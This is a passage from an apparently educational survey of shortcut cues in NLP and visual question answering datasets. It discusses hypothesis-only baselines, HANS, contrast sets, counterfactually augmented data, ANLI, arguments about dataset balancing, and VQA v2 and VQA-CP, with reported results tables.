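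The baseline gained nothing on the four smallest datasets. A neural network may have had too little data there to learn a cue that exists, so these results are only weak evidence that the datasets lack such cues. On DPR, the best published system had also scored only 49.5%, and a dataset on which every model is guessing will pass a partial-input check whether or not it is sound.

### Confounds that the baseline cannot find

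SICK passes the hypothesis-only check, but Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work by Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier showing that negation and the overlap of words between its two sentences were highly predictive of the label. Overlap is invisible to anyone who reads only one sentence. SNLI has a similar cue. In 8.8% of its entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis already appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. (The HANS test set, a later stress test, targets cues of this sort.)

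Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed an extreme case in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They added one meaningless code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), chosen so that the two together determined the label.

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
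| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, knowing one code word leaves all three labels equally likely, so neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only model can use the code. But a model that receives both sentences can get every answer right by learning the nine combinations, without understanding any English.

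Such a dataset would not be built by accident, so Feng and colleagues looked for a milder version in SNLI itself. They gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it correctly classified about 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying. From the hypothesis alone, the model predicted entailment. With the word "camera" added, it correctly predicted contradiction, apparently because children in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling.

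Feng and colleagues call the added word useless to a human reader. That is fair for "camera", but less so for their other example, "train", which helps the model conclude that a boy is playing with toys. The premise was about a toy train, so the word is somewhat relevant. Part of the 15% may therefore be ordinary inference from thin evidence. The constructed datasets are enough to prove the logical point, and the SNLI result suggests that it matters in practice.

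The limitation also affects datasets built using the baseline. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday situations, used adversarial filtering to select wrong answers that would fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. Feng and colleagues recount that BERT, a much stronger language model that read the whole input, then solved the dataset easily.

### Models that use the premise anyway

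A high hypothesis-only score is also easy to over-interpret, because a model that could ignore the premise may still use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with counterfactual pairs. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, so the examples were likely to contain cues. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicted the original premise, in which she walked the ox in a green field, but was entailed by the new premise, in which she rode it through the Sahara.

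They wrote 50 such edits for each of the six possible changes of label, and another 300 for a related task. A model that follows the cues in the hypothesis will keep giving the old answer, which is now wrong. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on both sentences of the ordinary SNLI data, gave the new answer.

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
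|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is about 73%, so the model was using the premise. A bag-of-words model that was also given both sentences reached only 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but does not prove that it is.

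They describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but their table shows that RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time when a neutral example became an entailment. Hypotheses written to be neutral tend to contain added details and purposes, and the model may have still associated these with neutrality even when the premise confirmed them. RoBERTa also scored 91% on the ordinary test, 18 points above its average on the edited SNLI examples. It did not rely on the cues alone, but they probably still distorted its inferences.

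The finding covers one model, two datasets and edits that the researchers had to write by hand. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) revisited the question and found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on the partial-input cues, depending on the task and data.

### Hypotheses written by language models

If workers' habits cause the problem, one could change the instructions or replace the workers. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tried other ways of eliciting sentences from people. The new procedures gave lower hypothesis-only scores than the standard one, but according to the paper, this might only reflect lower-quality data.

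In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave several language models nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results, using BERT and naive Bayes, a much simpler method based on word counts. The last column shows how often the researchers agreed with the labels when they checked 300 pairs from each source by hand.

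| Who wrote the hypotheses | Hypothesis only, naive Bayes | Hypothesis only, BERT | Labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4 produced the most accurate labels and also the strongest cues. Someone who checked only label accuracy would have preferred GPT-4's data to the workers' data.

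The models used much the same strategies as people, with less variety. Their entailed hypotheses use general words such as "person" and "outdoors", and their neutral ones add emotions or intentions. Their contradictions name incompatible activities, and the same ones recur often. In an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), Proebsting and Poliak report that "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, which is more than a fifth of the about 44,500 it wrote in the training data. With ten words as features, a naive Bayes classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data, but it barely beat guessing on SNLI.

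The workers and the models also shared some cues. A BERT classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's, compared with 72% of new hypotheses by the workers. One possible reason is that the models copied from the example in the instructions, as the workers seem to have done. Several of the telltale words, such as "There" for entailment, appear in the prompt.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. SNLI's workers had access to an FAQ that warned them not to reuse a sentence for many premises, while a language model that handles each premise separately has no record of what it wrote before. Proebsting and Poliak also used a single prompt and did not filter the output, though many dataset builders would. The models date from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for those of 2026. The experiment still shows that replacing workers with models does not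 in itself solve the problem, and that generated data need the hypothesis-only check at least as much as human data do.

### What the check would have cost

The baseline requires only the finished pairs, so SNLI's creators could have run it before release. They had already written most of the program, since their 2015 paper included a classifier with six groups of features, one of which recorded every word and adjacent word pair in the hypothesis. They retrained the classifier without some of the groups to see how much each contributed. It scored 78.2% with all the features and 50.4% without any features for particular words. They reported no run that used only the hypothesis words, as the baseline does.

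None of these studies reports a running time or a price. The check only required running an existing program once more, so it probably took one researcher a few hours. By comparison, 2,500 people wrote the more than half a million sentences in the dataset. The researchers could also have run the check on an early batch, while they could still change the writers' instructions.

SNLI, the field's main inference dataset, appeared in August 2015, but no one published a hypothesis-only score for it until Gururangan and colleagues did in March 2018, about two years and seven months later. For MultiNLI, first released in spring 2017, the delay was about eleven months. By March 2018, the best systems were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI, and researchers had already held a competition on MultiNLI, *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017).

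There had been earlier signs of the problem. Poliak and colleagues mention an unpublished student course project that had found the same fault in SNLI. They also cite 2017 work on a story-completion dataset, where a classifier did very well by comparing the style of two possible endings without using the story. The MultiNLI paper reports that 48% of the development pairs containing a negation were contradictions, and suggests that models might be using negation as a predictor. As with tempo in the Ballroom dataset, the researchers had measured a confound and reported it as one property of the data among others.

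After the check was published, *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used the development sets of both datasets to evaluate large language models.

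## Test sets rewritten to break the shortcut

Neither the hypothesis-only baseline nor an ordinary test set can show whether a model that reads both sentences depends on the cues in its data. In 2019 and 2020, four groups of researchers produced new examples on which a shortcut would give the wrong answer. The groups differed in who wrote the examples and whether the writers targeted a particular shortcut.

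### Templates in which word overlap misleads

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models predict entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise. A model could learn this rule from MultiNLI, where 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it. About half of those exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could handle them with another crude rule about negation.

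A held-out adversarial set is a test set, kept out of training, whose examples make a known shortcut fail. One such set, HANS, targets three versions of one shortcut.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap: anything built from the premise's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
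| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit in it follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

HANS has ten templates for each of the three versions of the shortcut. The shortcut gives the right answer in five of the ten and the wrong answer in the rest. HANS includes 1,000 examples of each template, for a total of 30,000. It uses only nouns that are plausible with the verbs, so that a model cannot succeed by judging which sentence sounds more likely. It has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%.

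McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. BERT was the best of them, scoring 84% on the ordinary test, but its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on whether the shortcut gave the right answer.

| Shortcut | BERT, shortcut right | BERT, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The other three models scored at most 11% on any group where the shortcut was wrong. The sentences are also fairly hard for people. Online workers who passed simple control questions averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes did not come from the shortcut.

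The researchers then added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the training data. BERT became almost perfect on HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI did not drop. But this success depended on which templates were included. When the only passive examples added were ones whose hypothesis did not follow, BERT got 0% on passives whose hypothesis did follow. In a separate run with the opposite selection, it got 0% on passives whose hypothesis did not follow. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, associating the passive itself with a label.

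Some of the benefit carried over to an unrelated set of sentences about comparisons. On pairs where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Test items edited by experts

Someone has to suspect a shortcut before writing templates against it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start instead from what a dataset is supposed to test, which its creators should already know. Their procedure has five steps:

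1. List the abilities that the dataset should test.
2. Draw some items from the finished test set.
3. Change each one slightly, so that the right answer changes but most of the wording stays.
4. Avoid looking at any model's answers while editing.
5. Count a model as consistent on an item only if it gets the original and every edited version right.

The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edits change the right answer but keep most of the words, so any cue in those words now appears with a different answer. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this a sensitivity test and distinguishes it from an invariance test, where the right answer should stay the same. Sturm's stretching of dance recordings was an invariance test.

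In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". Changing it to "with great urgency" makes it modify "demanded" instead. Gardner and colleagues made edits like this for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. These are six of the results, in percent. The DROP scores give partial credit for partly correct answers.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistent |
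|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Is a statement for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions needing counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

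Scores in the last column can't be compared fairly between datasets, because an item with five edited versions is harder to get entirely right than an item with one. The parser's grammar score of 17.3% is still notable because choosing randomly between the two possible attachments would get both sentences of a pair right 25% of the time. The parser consistently favored either "demanded" or "talks" and almost never switched in response to the rest of the sentence.

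The edited items might have been harder. To check, members of the research team who had not written the edits answered items from four of the datasets. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, and their largest fall on any dataset was 6.8 points.

For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Grammar edits took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues want creators to publish contrast sets with the dataset, before people draw conclusions from the scores. They also point out that a contrast set can reveal a model's faults but can't show that it has none, because a model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody wrote.

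### Texts revised until the label flips

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used similar edits for training as well as testing. They asked online workers to edit a film review so that the opposite verdict became true, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a "worst" scene to a "wildest" one and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The original and edited reviews form a counterfactual pair, two examples that differ only in what should decide the label.

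Workers also revised sentence pairs from SNLI, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. For a premise about students in a lecture hall, the hypothesis "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field". Other workers checked the labels. The project produced 2,440 revised reviews and about 9,000 revised sentence pairs, and cost $10,778.

The method relies on workers leaving words unrelated to the verdict unchanged. In the original reviews, "horror" tends to go with a negative verdict and "romantic" with a positive one. A worker reversing the verdict has no reason to change the genre, so the genre word appears in both versions of the review, with opposite labels. If a model trains on both versions, the word no longer predicts the label.

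The next table shows accuracy for a simple linear classifier based on word counts and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

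On their own, the revised reviews are no freer of misleading cues than the originals. A linear classifier trained only on them does badly on real reviews, so they must contain other such cues. Training on both sets together helps, though it lowers the score on the original test by one or two points. BERT was much less fragile even when trained only on the originals, perhaps because it had already been trained on a great deal of other text.

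For SNLI, Kaushik and colleagues report that a hypothesis-only model scored 69% when trained on the original data and 44% when trained on the combined data. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the first model trained on 500,000 pairs and the second on 8,300. A model trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 60.2%, so with equal amounts of data the drop is 16 points, which is still large.

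To see whether such training helps on data from elsewhere, Kaushik and colleagues tested five sentiment models on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp business reviews. Training on the combined data beat training on the same amount of original data in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and BERT gained about four to five points on each source.

Results for inference are less encouraging. William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman (2020) report that models trained on counterfactually augmented SNLI data generalise no better than models trained on ordinary SNLI data. Small edits may be part of the problem. Howard, Singer and colleagues argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, so they had a language model rewrite reviews more freely. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification both on the original dataset and on others, and in some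 settings worked better than training on the hand-edited reviews. The gains are therefore real for sentiment but doubtful for inference, where a premise and hypothesis can interact in many more ways than a worker will think to edit.

### Examples written to fool a running model

Unlike Gardner and colleagues, who kept models away from the people editing examples, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write examples against a model in *Adversarial NLI*. For their dataset, ANLI, an online worker received a premise of several sentences and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit that label, and immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model predicted the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it predicted a different label, two other people checked the hypothesis, and a third settled disagreements.

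For example, one premise was that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which is a contradiction, but the model labeled it entailment. One checker considered it neutral, and the third checker agreed with the worker.

Workers wrote examples in three rounds, trying to fool BERT in the first and several copies of RoBERTa in the other two. The RoBERTa models had also been trained on the examples from earlier rounds. The test sets contain only examples that fooled the model and passed the check. The table shows results for models later trained on all three rounds together with SNLI, MultiNLI and a converted fact-checking dataset. Random guessing scores 33% on each round.

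| Model | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) | MultiNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 60.2% |

In rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, RoBERTa gained less than three points from reading the premise, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign of how difficult the examples are. Hypothesis-only scores were 43% to 50%, well above the 33% expected by chance, though the paper describes them as slightly above chance. A hypothesis-only model trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, so the cues from those datasets didn't help. The workers seem to have avoided the old cues but left new ones, which a model can learn from ANLI's own training data.

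The ranking of the models also depends on which one the workers were trying to fool. RoBERTa beats BERT by 16 points in round 1, where BERT was the target, but by less than a point in the rounds written against RoBERTa. XLNet, which was never a target, is behind RoBERTa in round 1 and ahead of it in the other two. Gardner and colleagues had warned that writing examples against a model would tilt the data towards that model's failures, and these scores suggest that it did. Nie and colleagues used several copies of RoBERTa to avoid the weaknesses of any single one, but this was evidently not enough. They suggest using a more varied group of models in future rounds.

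In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object more broadly that adversarial test sets guarantee low scores for current models, but these scores are weak evidence about the ability the test was supposed to measure. They want better ordinary test sets, with more reliable labels and enough examples to tell good systems apart.

ANLI is easier to defend as training data. Adding it raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a separate stress test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but made almost no difference on the Hard part of SNLI (84.5% and 84.7%).

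### Should any single word predict the label?

All four methods try to stop a cue from predicting the answer, so someone has to decide which cues count as confounds. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the radical position that, in a test of language understanding, any individual word that predicts the label is a confound. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic review or after "not", and so judges the whole sentence. If "amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, that reflects how people write reviews. As with tempo in ballroom music, whether to remove this pattern depends on the purpose. Gardner and colleagues concede that someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use it, but someone who wants to test understanding should remove it.

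They turn this into a test that anyone can run on a finished dataset. If a word occurs n times and p is the share of those examples that should have a given label by chance, then

z = (observed share − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a word occurs in 400 hypotheses, 180 of them contradictions, in a dataset with three equally common labels. The observed share is 0.45 and the expected share is 1/3, so z = 0.1167/0.0236 ≈ 4.95. For a single word chosen in advance, a value this high would occur by chance less than once in a million times. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and with that many tests a few words will have high values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their 1% significance level by 28,000, which raises the threshold to about 4.96. This word falls just short of the threshold and would pass with one more contradiction.

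The statistic ranks words differently from PMI, the measure that Gururangan and colleagues used. These are invented words with their scores for contradiction:

| Occurrences | Contradictions | Share | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.10 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.30 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 1,700 | 85% | 0.94 | 49.0 |
| 40,000 | 14,000 | 35% | 0.05 | 7.1 |

PMI ranks the rare word first and would give almost no weight to the last one. The z statistic does the opposite because it measures how certain we can be that a link exists, and with 40,000 occurrences we can be certain of even a small imbalance. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for neutral are "for" and "to", which workers used to add purposes to neutral hypotheses.

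We can be certain that a word correlates with a label even when the correlation is too weak to help a model much, as when the word predicts the right label 35% of the time. Gardner and colleagues tried to show that such words matter anyway. They gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The researchers admit that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

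Their account of how such words arise is more troubling for dataset builders. A writer with two labels might start from unbiased examples but, with probability r, discard a negative example containing "amazing" and draw another. The positive share of the remaining examples with "amazing" is then 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. That gives a z of about 1 in 400 occurrences, too small to notice, but 10.5 in 40,000. More data from the same writers makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. Adding writers helps if their habits differ, but not if they have all read the same instructions.

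They also calculate when editing removes the problem. If edits to different words are independent, which they admit is unrealistic, the only practical way to make the edited texts unbiased is to flip the label about half the time. The 2020 contrast sets fit this prediction. Edits to BoolQ questions changed the answer a little less than half the time, and almost no word in the edited questions passed the threshold. Every IMDb edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews were as biased as the originals. The calculation covers only the edited texts, so this result does not count against Kaushik and colleagues, who trained on the originals and edits together.

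### Doubts about balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the argument about single words but object that it makes word pairs equally suspect. Consider four training examples: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word occurs once with each label, so the data are perfectly balanced. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will misread "not very good". The code words that Feng and colleagues added to SNLI had the same structure.

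One could also balance pairs of words, by including as many negative examples of "very good" as positive ones, but then a model could learn nothing from these examples. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes everything a model could learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that an intermediate level of balancing exists that removes the shortcuts and keeps the meaning, or that an algorithm could find it.

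Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that anyone should look for it. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, so a reader needs defaults. Someone who gets a present is probably happy, and a question about the US president probably refers to the current one. These assumptions sometimes fail, but a model without them would interpret language less well. They would rather give models more context, let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and train them on fewer task-specific examples.

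This objection is stronger against balancing training data than against balancing a test. Writing a contrast set doesn't require removing "amazing" from the training reviews, and a model that knows the word's usual meaning should still notice when a sentence reverses it. Schwartz and Stanovsky also say that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve generalisation. Their objection does apply to test items that are ambiguous without a default, because a balanced test would penalise a sensible guess on those items.

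Another response is that cues differ in kind. Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates two questions that the single-word argument treats as one. The first is whether a cue is informative, meaning that it predicts the label in the data. The second is whether the label would stay the same if the cue changed, in which case a model should ignore the cue. Both "horror" and "amazing" can predict the verdict of a film review. Changing the genre should not change the verdict, but replacing "amazing" with "dull" often changes it. Eisenstein regards a cue as particularly troubling when it predicts the label even though changing it should make no difference, because such links often fail to hold in new data.

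*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label does depend on many of the cues researchers call spurious, though not on them alone. For example, a model needs to take account of "not", but it would be wrong to always treat the word as a sign of contradiction. Balancing the labels that occur with such cues, or making a model ignore them, is therefore the wrong goal. The z statistic cannot distinguish these cues from irrelevant ones, so it is best used to list words for a person to judge.

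### How long the sets stay difficult

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which researchers publish a harder dataset, others build larger models that solve it, and the cycle repeats. They list six datasets that researchers made harder by filtering out easy examples. Models essentially solved all six within a year or two. Accuracy on HellaSWAG, for example, rose from 47% to 93%. Nie and colleagues expected something similar, but said they could always collect another round of data.

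The scores given here for HANS, contrast sets, revised texts and ANLI come from models of 2019 and 2020, so they don't show how systems of 2025 and 2026 would perform. A high score from a newer system would also be hard to interpret, because these examples and their answers have been public for years and the system may have trained on them, which would be label leakage. A newly written contrast set would avoid this and take about a week of work. The latest counterfactual data discussed here, Howard and colleagues' rewritten reviews and Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises, date from 2022, so they don't show whether researchers were still building such sets in 2025 and 2026.

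## Picture questions answered without the picture

In visual question answering, a program receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and must reply in a word or a short phrase. A program that receives only the question is like the hypothesis-only models, which were given one sentence of a pair. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers built the field's main dataset and repaired it twice, but after each repair programs could still score points without the photograph.

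*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original dataset, which has 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. Online workers saw a photograph and wrote a question that a "smart robot" probably could not answer but any person looking at the scene could. Ten other workers then answered it. A program gets full marks for an answer if at least three of the ten gave it, two-thirds if two did, and one-third if one did.

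The workers' instructions were to ask only questions that needed the image. To see whether they had, the researchers tested people and neural networks with and without the photographs, on slightly different test sets.

| Who answers | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7% | 70.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| People, question only | 40.8% | 67.6% | 25.8% | 21.2% |
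| Network, question only | 50.4% | 78.4% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Network, question and photograph | 57.8% | 80.5% | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| People, question and photograph | 83.3% | 95.8% | 83.4% | 72.7% |

The photograph added seven points to the network's score overall, but only two on yes/no questions. The network trained without photographs also scored almost ten points higher than people who answered without them. Those people relied on common sense alone, while the network had learned which answers were common in this dataset.

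Agrawal and colleagues ran a partial-input baseline before releasing VQA, whereas SNLI was released without one. They called the result surprisingly good and suggested that the network was exploiting statistical regularities in the questions. But they used the score mainly as a baseline for their full model to beat, and released the dataset unchanged.

### A second photograph for each question

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) counted some of the regularities that make it possible to answer without the picture. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87% accuracy. One cause was that the workers who wrote the questions were looking at the photograph, and people mostly ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture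 when there is one.

To fix this, "yes" and "no" answers had to be balanced for each question, not just across the whole dataset, because the usual answer depends on the wording. Questions starting "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, while those starting "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time.

An earlier project, *Yin and Yang* (2015), had done this for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, giving nearly every question one scene where the answer was "yes" and a closely related one where it was "no". Workers could make the second scene by editing the clip art. They could not edit photographs in this way, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a suitable photograph that already existed:

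1. Take a photograph, question and answer from the original dataset.
2. Find the 24 most similar photographs, comparing them by the internal features of an image-recognition network.
3. Ask a worker to choose one for which the question still makes sense but has a different answer.
4. Collect ten new answers for the chosen photograph.

The result, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-photograph pairs, nearly twice as many as the original. The table shows how models did when trained and tested on the old and new data. MCB had won the 2016 competition on the original dataset.

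| Model | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Simple network with photograph | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

All the models lost six or seven points on the new test, so the ones that received the photograph had also been relying on the usual answers. Retraining recovered most of MCB's loss, but partly because the training set was twice as large. When retrained on the same amount of data as before, MCB reached 56.1%.

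The question-only model still scored 43%. It gives the same answer for both photographs in a pair, so it can still be right about one of them. Workers also found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions (the collection may have no banana that isn't yellow), and in about 9% of the pairs the new answer was the same as the old one. Out of 100 original questions, 22 have one photograph and 78 have two, which makes 178 test items. A perfect guesser could get 22 + 78 + 7 = 107 of them right, or 60%. This is a rough calculation that assumes one acceptable answer per item, but it shows that pairing limits the score a model can get by guessing blind without reducing it to zero. Counting a pair only when both answers are right, as contrast sets do, would bring the blind score close to zero.

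### Changing the usual answers between training and test

The training and test parts of VQA v2 still had similar answer frequencies, so a model could score higher by memorizing them. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that advantage without collecting new data. They pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by their opening words and their answer. For example, all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group, and those with the answer "black" another. They then put each group entirely into either the training part or the test part. They also tried to ensure that words and answers in the test part appeared somewhere in training.

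The result, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), is a counterfactual split, a division of the data in which the link between a suspected cue and the label is changed or reversed in the test set. Here the cue is the question's opening words. The researchers trained each model on the ordinary split and again on the new one.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the opening words | 32.1% | 8.8% |
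| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| NMN | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| SAN | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

These drops are far larger than those on VQA v2. On yes/no questions, MCB fell from 77.9% to 41.0%, which is worse than random guessing. The ranking of the models also changed, with NMN overtaking SAN.

The test is harsh because its correct answers were almost never right in training for questions with the same opening. A model could interpret pictures quite well and still fail by using a sensible default whenever the picture was unclear. The fall in scores therefore shows that these models relied heavily on the usual answers, but it doesn't measure how poorly they interpreted pictures.

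Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, based on SAN, that separated recognising what was in the picture from working out what kind of answer the question needed. It scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, about six points more than SAN, but did nearly four points worse than SAN on the ordinary VQA v2.

### Methods that learned the reversal

Other researchers then built methods to do well on VQA-CP, and scores rose. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, argued that much of this progress was illusory. VQA-CP put each group of questions entirely in either the training set or the test set, so answers that were common in training for a given opening tended to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A method could exploit this roughly inverse relationship without getting any better at using the picture.

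To prove it, they wrote a program that ignored the picture and everything in the question except its opening words. It chose answers at random, with each answer's probability inversely proportional to its frequency among training questions with the same opening. If 900 of those questions had the answer "yes" and 100 had "no", the program would answer "no" 90% of the time. They also tested an ordinary trained model with its top-ranked answer blocked. The table gives the scores on yes/no questions.

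| Method | Questions held out from training | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Random, using training frequencies | 70.1% | 25.9% |
| Random, using inverted frequencies | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary trained model | 79.5% | 43.0% |
| Same model, first choice forbidden | 44.1% | 82.4% |

Random guessing with inverted frequencies beat the best published method listed by ten points on these questions, where that method scored 72.8%. On number questions, this guessing scored 49.3%, against 31.1% for the best published method. Guessing failed on the remaining questions because they have too many possible answers.

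Two habits had helped to hide the problem. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so most researchers adjusted their methods using the test set, which can fit a method to the reversal even if nobody intends it. They also checked that a method still worked on ordinary questions by retraining it on VQA v2, where answers are more balanced and there is little to reverse. The retrained model could therefore do well on ordinary questions even when the original did not. In one of Teney and colleagues' own experiments, a penalty on answering without visual evidence raised the overall VQA-CP score from 38.8% to 55.4%, higher than any published method in their comparison. On questions held out from the VQA-CP training data, it lowered the score from 64.7% to 54.2%. When the model was retrained on VQA v2, the loss appeared to be less than three points.

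They recommended holding out 8,000 training questions so that the same trained model could be tested on both kinds of data, and concentrating on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. With a weaker penalty, their method gained two points on those questions in the VQA-CP test and lost about two on the held-out ones, which they considered a possible sign of real improvement.

The 2017 result still holds despite this criticism, because the models in that study were not designed for VQA-CP. Their sharp drop in accuracy is good evidence of a shortcut. The split became unreliable once researchers knew how the cue would change in the test set and could build that knowledge into their methods. Teney and colleagues suggested that future datasets use several splits, each changing a different cue by a different amount, which would be harder to exploit.

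### Training a blind model on the test set

Later benchmarks were often too small to include a training set, and the models tested on them had already been trained on much of the internet. Researchers usually checked these benchmarks with a blind test, which gives a trained model the questions without the pictures. This shows which questions that model can already answer, but not how much another model could learn to guess from patterns in the benchmark.

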